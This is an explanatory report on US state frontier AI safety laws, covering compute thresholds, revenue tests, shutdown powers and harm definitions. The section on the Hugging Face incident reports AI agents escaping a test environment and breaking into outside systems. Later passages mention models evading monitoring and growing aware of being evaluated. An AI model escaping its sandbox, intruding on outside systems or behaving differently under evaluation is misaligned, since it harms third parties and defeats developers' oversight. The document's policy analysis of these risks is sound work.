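# Safety laws for the largest AI models: coverage thresholds, shutdown powers and state oversight

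## The laws, the bills and the terms they use

Frontier AI safety laws put duties on the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. Their narrow purpose is to lower the chance that such a model helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carries out a damaging cyberattack or escapes its developer's control. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws. California's has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027. The first bill of this kind was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Congress has not passed an equivalent.

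### How developers build a large model

The laws and bills concern generative models, which are programs that produce text, computer code, images or sound in response to a request. A large model consists mostly of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines each of these numbers as a "model weight", a parameter that is adjusted in training and helps determine how inputs become outputs.

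An algorithm, not a programmer, sets the values of a model's weights during training. The developer starts with random values, feeds the model an enormous body of text and other data, and has it predict the next piece of each passage. After every batch of predictions, the algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This process repeats over trillions of words. It produces abilities that nobody specifically put there, so a developer has to test a model to find out whether it can do something dangerous. The Illinois and New York statutes use the term "foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to many distinct tasks.

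Developers usually keep adjusting a model's weights after the first long training run. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data, for instance to make a model follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Fine-tuning can cost very little compared with the original run, and anyone who has the weights can do it. A user can therefore train the refusals out of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, and its developer cannot recall the copies.

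Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. All three state laws draw their line at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Engineers estimate the figure with a rule of thumb: six operations per weight per token, a token being a word or part of one. A model with 500 billion weights that trains on 34 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.4 × 10^13) ≈ 1.02 × 10^26 operations,

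which puts it just over the line. (Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, and then only that fraction counts.) For a sense of the machinery involved, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the final text of SB 1047, defined a regulated computing cluster as one with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would need a million seconds, or not quite twelve days, to reach 10^26 at full speed. Real training runs achieve only part of the theoretical speed and take correspondingly longer.

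A foundation model whose training compute exceeds the threshold is a frontier model. New York and Illinois count the compute from the original training run and from any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes a developer later applies to the model, so a model can become a frontier model after its first training ends.

### Why lawmakers single out a few companies

SB 1047 paired its compute threshold with a cost threshold of $100 million for a single training run. A threshold that few companies can reach appeals to legislatures partly because the duties fall on firms that can afford them, and not on start-ups or university laboratories. Legislatures also expect danger to appear first in the largest models. Models have generally grown more capable as developers used more compute on them, so the largest are the most likely to give expert-level help with a weapon. The developer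 is also the only party that can test a model and fix it before others get access to it.

The legislative record shows what motivated lawmakers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing on SB 1047, began with recent advances in processing power and the growth of large data sets. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), written for a June hearing, opened with a letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies. The employees expected great benefits from the technology but also listed serious risks, including a loss of control over autonomous systems that could result in human extinction.

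New York's legislators gave a more modest reason in the findings of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). They observed that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them provide information that is consistent and sufficient to protect the public. On the danger itself, they wrote only that "there is concern" that advanced systems could have catastrophic capabilities. None of these findings cites a disaster that a model has already caused. The case for the laws was precautionary from the start and rests heavily on warnings from people who work for the companies concerned.

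Several terms recur in all three laws. A frontier developer is anyone who trains, or begins to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer, which has heavier duties, is one that had more than $500 million in revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in one incident and by one of several listed routes, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. The frontier AI framework is the published document in which a large frontier developer explains how it assesses and manages that risk. A critical safety incident is an event that the developer must report to the state. SB 1047 instead regulated "covered models" and aimed to prevent "critical harm", meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or something of comparable gravity.

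### From SB 1047 to three state laws

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The Senate first passed it 32 to 1. After heavy lobbying and several rounds of amendment, the Assembly approved it 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the amended text 30 to 9 the next day, according to the bill's Wikipedia article.

The bill that reached the governor would have required developers to have a written safety and security protocol, and the technical ability to shut a covered model down promptly, before they started training it. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 they would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and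 the attorney general could have sued over violations. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, mainly because it sorted models by size and cost and ignored how people would use them. The legislature did not override the veto, and CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a page in the news organization's legislative tracker, lists the bill as failed.

Newsom then asked a group of academic experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, favored transparency through published safety information, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and outside evaluation. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted key elements of the report, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

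Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after the veto. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, described a tumultuous year of negotiations behind the law and suggested that other states might use it as a template. It requires much less than SB 1047 did. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, developers must disclose whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risk, but the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers must also report incidents within 15 days. SB 53 keeps, almost intact, SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. It also bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

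New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), in June 2025, before California settled on its final wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19. The law firm Alston & Bird pointed out that President Trump had issued an executive order against burdensome state AI laws eight days earlier. (Federal law displacing state law is called preemption.) In a memorandum accompanying her signature, quoted in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul complained that the bill put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", and she announced an agreement with the legislature to change it.

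The amending act, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the operative article of the first version with a new one, in which most definitions match California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* summarized the proposal as four demands on developers, which were to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The final text keeps the plan and the incident reports but has no audit requirement and no section on whistleblowers. Supervision moved from the attorney general to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers in the state. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, called some of the remaining provisions a marked departure from California's law. For example,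 developers in New York have 72 hours to report an incident, and the new office can write further rules.

Illinois was the third state to pass such a law and moved the fastest. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the bill, titled "BUSINESS-TECH", stalled in April 2025 and sat idle for a year. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first of four floor amendments on May 11, 2026. The Senate passed the amended bill 52 to 5 ten days later, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27. The Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper, reported that later amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the AI developer Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency, among others. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July and, according to Capitol News Illinois, said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation. SB 315 closely follows the other two laws and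 adds a yearly independent audit of each large frontier developer.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the laws of three large states are now so similar that they in effect set a national compliance standard, because developers will offer their models in those states and everywhere else. This is largely right for definitions; New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in the same words. It is less true of deadlines, audits and regulators, which developers still have to track separately for each state.

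### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, the month Pritzker signed SB 315, ChatGPT developer OpenAI disclosed an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and data sets online. AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks with little supervision, had got out of a test environment and broken into outside systems. Anthropic has also disclosed intrusions by its own agents. Bloomberg reported on December 4, in a story that Reuters relayed, that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

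The incident revived a debate among American lawmakers that had quieted after the veto of SB 1047. The models had caused trouble for third parties while their developer was still testing them, a stage at which the state laws have limited effect. Transparency reports are due only when a developer releases a model, and none of the three laws requires a developer to be able to stop one. SB 1047 would have required that ability before training began. Proposals in Congress and California have since brought the idea back in two forms. A law can require a shutdown capability, which is the developer's technical ability to halt a model it controls and which the press usually calls a "kill switch". It can also let a government issue an emergency shutdown order, a binding instruction to slow, suspend or stop a model. California has also sued OpenAI.

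### When each law begins to apply

Published summaries disagree about the dates, and some are wrong. For New York, Alston & Bird gave March 19, 2026, which was correct for the first version, due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. The amending act replaced that clause with a date of January 1, 2027. Hochul signed the amendment eight days after the original date, so on a literal reading the first version was briefly in force. *From Transparency to Oversight*, an alert from the law firm Kilpatrick, gave July 1, 2027, which has no basis in the final text.

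The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Daily Herald reported that lawmakers had moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028, but the later date applies only to the framework and the audits. From the start of 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state and pay a fee, and the whistleblower protections apply. The requirements for incident and transparency reports also start then, since the Illinois General Assembly set no later date for them. During 2027, a large developer's transparency report must therefore summarize risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require it to have. This should matter little in practice, because a company of that size that operates in California already needs a framework there.

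The table gives the dates in the New York and Illinois statutes and in the final text of SB 1047. SB 53 took effect on the January 1 after its signing, the usual date for a California statute, and SB 1047 would have done the same.

| Measure | Status on December 5, 2026 | Effective dates | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | None. Most duties would have begun January 1, 2025; audits January 1, 2026 | Would have been the attorney general, with a Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations |
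| California SB 53 | Signed September 29, 2025; in force | January 1, 2026 | Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports; attorney general sues |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 19, 2025; rewritten March 27, 2026; not yet in force | January 1, 2027; the new office's first annual report is due January 1, 2028 | Office within the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues |
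| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; not yet in force | January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general sues |

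## Deciding which companies and models to cover

Lawmakers want to cover models that could help cause a catastrophe, but nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists. The laws and bills instead determine coverage by the amount of computation used in training, the cost of that computation, or the size of the company. The choice of measure matters more than it did in 2024. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year fall below the threshold in all three state laws.

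### The tests and their wording

The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on models above it. The order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the larger number was already in SB 1047. The state laws now use the same figure and count "integer or floating-point operations" of any precision, so an 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a more demanding 32-bit one.

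The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold ten times lower. Under the Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes of any model above 10^25 operations. A developer may try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold after considering factors such as its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. In the American statutes, by contrast, the compute figure determines whether a model is covered.

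The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if it met both a compute test and a $100 million cost test. Developers had to calculate the cost using average cloud computing prices when training began. The first version of New York's RAISE Act used the same two figures and imposed duties only on companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. The 2026 amendment dropped these cost tests, but another appeared that July in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu's bill about shutting AI systems down. It covers a system, regardless of the number of operations, if the computing power behind it would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing market price, as the Secretary of Homeland Security determines it.

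Legislators added the revenue test late in SB 53's passage. According to a California Assembly (2025) analysis, committee amendments set it at $100 million in annual revenue to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. Legislators later raised it to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed these and other changes to concerns from the bill's opponents. The test counts all the revenue of a company and its affiliates, whatever they sell. Lieu's bill also uses $500 million but counts only revenue from the covered technology. A supermarket chain that trains a large model for its own use would therefore meet California's revenue test but not Lieu's. Lieu's bill could still cover a company that has trained no models, if it earns that much by offering customers a system built on someone else's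 model.

None of the three state laws covers a model because of what it can do. Capability matters only once a model is covered, when a large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a frontier model has dangerous abilities.

| Measure | Test for the model | Test for the company | Who can change the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million; separate test for fine-tuned models | None | State agency, yearly, for the operation counts only |
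| RAISE Act, first text | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million; separate test for distilled models | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Legislature |
| SB 53 (same figures in New York and Illinois) | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties | In California, the Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10^25 operations; designation by capability | None | European Commission |
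| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Computing worth over $100 million | At least $500 million in revenue from the technology | Secretary of Homeland Security, yearly |

### Counting the operations and pricing them

A developer can estimate where a model will fall before training it. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens needs

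6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations,

which is 4 percent under the line. Later reinforcement learning counts too. If the developer spends another 5 percent on it, the total comes to 1.008 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model. The developer could stay under by dropping a few percent of the training text, and the model would hardly be worse for it.

The price of 10^26 operations depends on the speed of the chips, how busy the developer keeps them and what they cost to rent. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip when SB 1047 passed, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose a training run achieves 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14. Then

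10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

Training a model with 10^26 operations costs $139 million at $2 per chip-hour and $100 million at $1.44. A developer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic, which the same chip handles twice as fast, would pay about $69 million at the $2 rate. SB 1047 would not have covered that model, despite its 10^26 operations, because it cost less than $100 million.

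By the same calculation, the $100 million threshold in Lieu's bill corresponds to 7.2 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic at $2 an hour and 40 percent utilization, a little less than the state threshold. If rents halve, it corresponds to 1.44 × 10^26. A cost test therefore exempts larger training runs as computing gets cheaper, while developers are also learning to get more out of each operation. The bill also leaves unclear which date's prices apply. SB 1047 fixed the price at the start of training, but the "prevailing" price in Lieu's bill could be the price when coverage is checked, in which case an old system might drop out of coverage without being changed.

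### Fine-tuned and distilled models

A drafter also has to decide when an altered copy of a model becomes a new model and who is responsible for it. SB 1047 set two thresholds for fine-tuning a covered model, 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. Anyone who reached both would have created a new covered model and become its developer. With less fine-tuning, the copy would have been a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have had to consider what such copies might do before releasing the original model. For an open-weight model, that included copies altered by strangers. At the prices assumed above, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, so very few strangers would have become responsible for their copies.

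The clause on fine-tuned derivatives listed copies whose fine-tuning took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $10,000 to remove its refusals was neither a new covered model nor a derivative. The drafters can hardly have meant this, since cheap fine-tuning is the obvious way to make a safe model dangerous. The bill required courts to construe it liberally, and it separately required developers to test for the risks of later modification. Still, anyone who copies the clause should close this gap first.

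The state laws add the compute used for fine-tuning to the original total, which could make a small company a frontier developer for lightly fine-tuning somebody else's frontier model. California's SB 53 avoids this by defining a frontier developer by how much computing power that person has used or intends to use. A company that adds 10^24 operations to a downloaded model has used only 10^24, so it does not become a frontier developer. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25, close to SB 1047's figure.

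Distillation is harder to deal with, because a small model trained on the outputs of a large one picks up much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. The first RAISE text covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. SB 53 has no equivalent. Its compute total includes what a developer uses for a model and its predecessors, but it is far from clear that a separate "teacher" model counts as a predecessor.

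### Capable models below the line

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post, also on December 4, that some of the models below that threshold advanced the frontier and that several used far less computation. The Chinese technology site IT之家 covered his post in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026).

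Reinforcement learning does not make up the difference. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from McCandlish that the figures include training after the first long run. A reply there notes that, since the claim covers only "most" models, Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10^26. That seems likely, and it would mean the state laws still cover Anthropic as a company. Earlier models fell below the threshold too. In March 2025 the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog a note reporting what Anthropic had said about Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to the note, the model was below 10^26 operations and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, though future models would be much bigger. Sonnet 3.7 would have met neither of SB 1047's tests for coverage.

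The reason is mostly better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls roughly sixfold a year. It uses a statistical model that places AI models and benchmarks on a single scale, which allows comparisons between systems that never took the same test. At that rate, a developer can match a model trained with 10^26 operations using 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 two years later. Newsom signed SB 53 fourteen months ago. If the rate has held, the ability that required 10^26 operations then now requires about 1.2 × 10^25.

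The sixfold figure is uncertain, partly because developers keep their training compute secret, so researchers have to estimate it. McCandlish wrote that outsiders have generally overestimated Anthropic's compute. If a study overestimates a recent model's compute, it will understate the gain in efficiency, so the error may well make the problem look smaller than it is.

This matters legally because SB 53 places duties on companies but defines those duties by reference to frontier models. According to the National Law Review's summary, every frontier developer must publish transparency reports and report safety incidents, while large ones must also publish a framework and send the state regular assessments of the risk from using their models internally. A company with $10 billion in revenue and one model above the compute threshold would still be a large frontier developer if it then released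 a second, more capable model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations. But its framework and its assessments of internal use could leave out the second model, and it would not owe a transparency report when it released it. Even if the second model escaped control and killed someone, the company would not have to report it, because the law defines a critical safety incident in terms of frontier models.

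Whistleblower protections depend on who the employer is, so the company's staff would keep them. A company that has never started training a frontier model has no duties under the law, however capable its models are.

Anthropic publishes safety reports on its smaller models anyway, and other leading developers do much the same. But legislators passed these laws because they did not want to rely on voluntary publication. McCandlish also wrote that the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they depend on a compute threshold. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim, since OpenAI does not publish its training compute either.

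### The dispute over compute

The best defense of compute thresholds, Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommended them as a first filter, not as a measure of danger. Compute is practical for this purpose because it tends to rise with capability and cost, developers can calculate it before training starts, and outsiders can partly check it against data center records. Heim and Koessler thought that crossing the threshold should lead to notification and then to closer scrutiny, such as tests and risk assessments, to determine what precautions a model needs. They also wanted regulators to update the threshold and supplement it with other measures.

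By that standard, the state laws use compute reasonably well at the upper end. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations triggers publication and reporting requirements, which are a small burden on a large company if the model turns out to be harmless. But the laws have no way to cover a model that the compute threshold misses.

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), on the grounds that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small recent models already outperformed much larger ones from a year or two before, and developers could improve a model with very little extra training compute, for example by giving it tools or letting it work longer on each answer. A fixed threshold was, in Hooker's view, a guess about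 where danger will appear, and governments had offered little evidence for the numbers they chose. Hooker suggested adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining compute with other indicators to measure risk.

Later evidence mostly favors Hooker. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining, the first long run on raw text, accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute when European legislators drafted the AI Act, and it was a decent guide to ability. The paper finds that both points have become steadily less true. Developers now rely heavily on distillation, model-written training text and reinforcement learning, and regulations often fail to count the compute used for these methods.

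OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a common speed limit based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In his post, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), Kaplan compared that measure with Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than either, at 0.876, and scored 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The state laws are less prone to this problem because they count reinforcement learning, but a count of operations, like a loss figure, does not distinguish efficient training from wasteful training.

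Newsom objected more broadly when he vetoed SB 1047. In his veto message, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that it would have imposed strict standards on even basic functions if a large system performed them. But he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

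Of these two arguments, only the one about smaller models has held up. Considering where a model is used makes sense for a system that screens job applicants or sets bail. It fits the harms in SB 1047 poorly, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous in an ordinary chat window, and its developer cannot know in advance who will use it. Biden's order addressed specialized models by setting a much lower threshold for those trained on biological data, but no state has adopted that lower threshold. SB 53, which Newsom signed, keeps SB 1047's 10^26 threshold and mainly lightens the duties. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature conceded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed.

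An alternative is to test capability directly. Kaplan favors benchmarks that developers run on finished models, along with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. The scale that Ho and colleagues devised shows that a single capability score is feasible. But a capability test yields a result only after training, when the most dangerous period of internal use may already have begun. The developer also usually runs the tests, and a company that would rather not be covered has little reason to bring out its model's full capability. Kaplan cautions that newer models are increasingly aware of being evaluated, which makes the results harder to interpret. A capability test therefore works better as a way to catch models that a compute filter has missed than as the only test for coverage.

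### Lowering the line

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the threshold of 10^26 training operations a starting point, according to McCandlish. Since June 2026, it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has campaigned against an Anthropic-drafted bill since it began to circulate in Congress. In an October post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. At the end of November, he added that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 associated with leading models. The cost of compliance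 could then give the best-funded laboratories an edge over smaller rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

Sacks is right about the number of models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. Any fixed threshold will cover more models each year as computing gets cheaper, and Epoch AI concluded that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. That advice points in the opposite direction from Anthropic's, but both follow from the same trend, in which a fixed threshold covers more unremarkable models over time and misses more of the efficient, capable ones.

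Kumar and Manning also looked at a relative threshold, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. It gives a much steadier count of about 14 to 16 new models a year. However, it would not solve the present problem, because if the largest run is near 10^27, as Sacks suggests, the relative threshold would be 10^26, which is the threshold the states already use.

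A size test for companies would meet most of Sacks's objection about start-ups. If the lower threshold applied only to developers with over $500 million in revenue, a small company could train a model at 10^25 operations without taking on any duties until its revenue passed that level. The objection would still apply to a bill that used 10^25 alone. Lowering the threshold is also a temporary fix. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, they would offset a tenfold cut in the threshold in about fifteen months.

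### Covering companies instead of models

If a model's properties are poor guides, a law could select companies instead. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published in June 2025 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They would apply the rules to the few firms that spend very large sums on AI research and development. They argue that much of the risk comes from how a company behaves: how well it guards its models' weights, what it does with unreleased models, and whether its staff can raise concerns. These practices extend across many models and training runs. A spending test would also exempt universities and start-ups, and developers could not avoid it by making a training run a few percent smaller.

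California's own experts were more doubtful about general developer-level thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advised against them because they can miss small companies with powerful models and catch large companies that are far from the frontier. It considered compute the most attractive cost-based measure, though best combined with others.

A laboratory can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a leading model before it has any revenue. Under the state laws, it would be a frontier developer if its model exceeded the compute threshold, but not a large one. Because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year, a company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would stay out of the large category until January 2028. Spending on AI is a better measure because training a leading model requires it, but it is harder to verify and depends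 on what accountants classify as research.

The two approaches work well together. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would reserve its full licensing scheme for companies with very large revenue and AI spending, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*. SB 53 already combines the two in a way, but it uses the company test only to narrow its coverage, and a large company's model must still pass 10^26 before most duties apply. A legislature could instead select companies by spending or revenue and apply the duties to their most capable models, regardless of the compute used to train them. A separate compute or capability test could cover small firms with unusually powerful models. This arrangement would have covered the Claude models that Kaplan describes and exempted nearly all the start-ups that Sacks worries about.

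### Who may change the numbers

Every side in this dispute expects the figures to go out of date, so the power to change them is almost as important as the figures. SB 1047 would have required the Government Operations Agency to reset both operation counts by January 2027 and every year after that, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The agency would have had to consider how much compute had gone into models that people had identified as likely to cause critical harm, so evidence about capability would have influenced the threshold. But the agency could not have changed the $100 million cost test, which would have risen only with inflation. At the prices used above, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, but lowering the operation count to that level would not have covered any additional models costing less than $100 million.

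SB 53 originally let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with an annual report to the Legislature in which the Department of Technology recommends changes. The first report is due by January 1, 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie guide to putting SB 53 into practice, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the state's approach for years. Several contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives incident reports.

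Even if legislators accept the department's advice at once, an ordinary bill they pass in 2027 takes effect in January 2028, when SB 53 will be more than two years old. At a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, developers could by then match the ability of a 2025 model at the threshold with about a fiftieth of the compute.

Lieu's bill sets a much faster schedule. The Secretary of Homeland Security would rewrite the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. The Secretary would weigh the burden on small businesses against the need to cover work that could advance cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear capabilities, and would also consider how developers make their model weights available. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would stay exempt whatever the Secretary decided.

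Letting a regulator change thresholds quickly creates political opposition, because the regulator could lower them to cover developers that Congress never meant to include. Mowshowitz describes an early analysis of the FRONTIER Act that found no ban on open-weight models in the text but still condemned the bill, because an official could later move the thresholds. A statute can limit that danger by setting a minimum threshold that the regulator can't go below, or by exempting companies under a certain size. It could also let the regulator add individual models after a hearing, as the European Commission can, without changing the rule for everyone else.

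## Defining the harm the law is meant to prevent

A law's definition of harm determines what the companies it covers must plan for, report and in some cases prevent. The numerical thresholds range from 10 casualties to 100 and from $100 million in damage to $1 billion, but the wording around them often matters more. For example, California's SB 53 does not treat the risk of a cyberattack that kills a thousand people as "catastrophic" if a human hacker directs the attack with a model's help, but it does make a single death reportable if it results from the theft of a model's weights.

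### The four definitions

| Measure and term | Casualties | Damage | How the harm must come about |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed), "critical harm" | "Mass casualties" | $500 million or more | A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (casualties only); a cyberattack on critical infrastructure; a crime by a model with limited human oversight; anything of comparable gravity |
| RAISE Act, first text, "critical harm" | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | $1 billion or more | A weapon of the same kinds; a crime by a model with no meaningful human intervention |
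| SB 53 (same wording in New York and Illinois), "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | In a single incident: expert-level help with such a weapon; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model with no meaningful human oversight; a model's evasion of control |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed), "covered incident" | 10 or more dead | $100 million or more | Conduct that a developer or operator did not intend; three other kinds of incident count without any damage |

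SB 1047 covered the widest range of ways a model could cause harm. In the California Legislature's final text, the weapons clause set no dollar threshold, so a radiological device that contaminated a port but killed nobody could qualify only under the clause on comparable harms. The cyber clause covered attacks that a model carried out and attacks for which it gave "precise instructions". The target had to be critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health in the state. The crime clause applied to conduct that, if a person had done it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. This wording avoids the need to prove a program's state of mind, which nobody can do.

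The bill never defined "mass casualties", so a court would have had to guess how many deaths or injuries the term required. Congress has defined a "mass killing" as three or more deaths in one incident, in a law on federal help with investigations, while emergency planners use "mass casualty" for any event that overwhelms local hospitals. The $500 million figure next to the term in the bill suggests that the drafters had at least dozens of deaths in mind.

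The first RAISE text, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), replaced the vague phrase with a number and dropped the separate cyber clause. It counted a cyberattack only if the attack was a crime that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. SB 53 then named cyberattacks again, on any target, but still required that no human meaningfully oversee the model. As a result, SB 53 covers a model that helps a person build a weapon but not one that helps a person hack a power grid, whereas SB 1047 would have covered both.

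SB 53 also requires the harm to arise from a single incident. If a model stole $10,000 from each of 150,000 people over six months, the total would be $1.5 billion, but the statute does not specify whether that is one incident or 150,000. SB 1047 partly dealt with this by counting a "series of cyberattacks" together.

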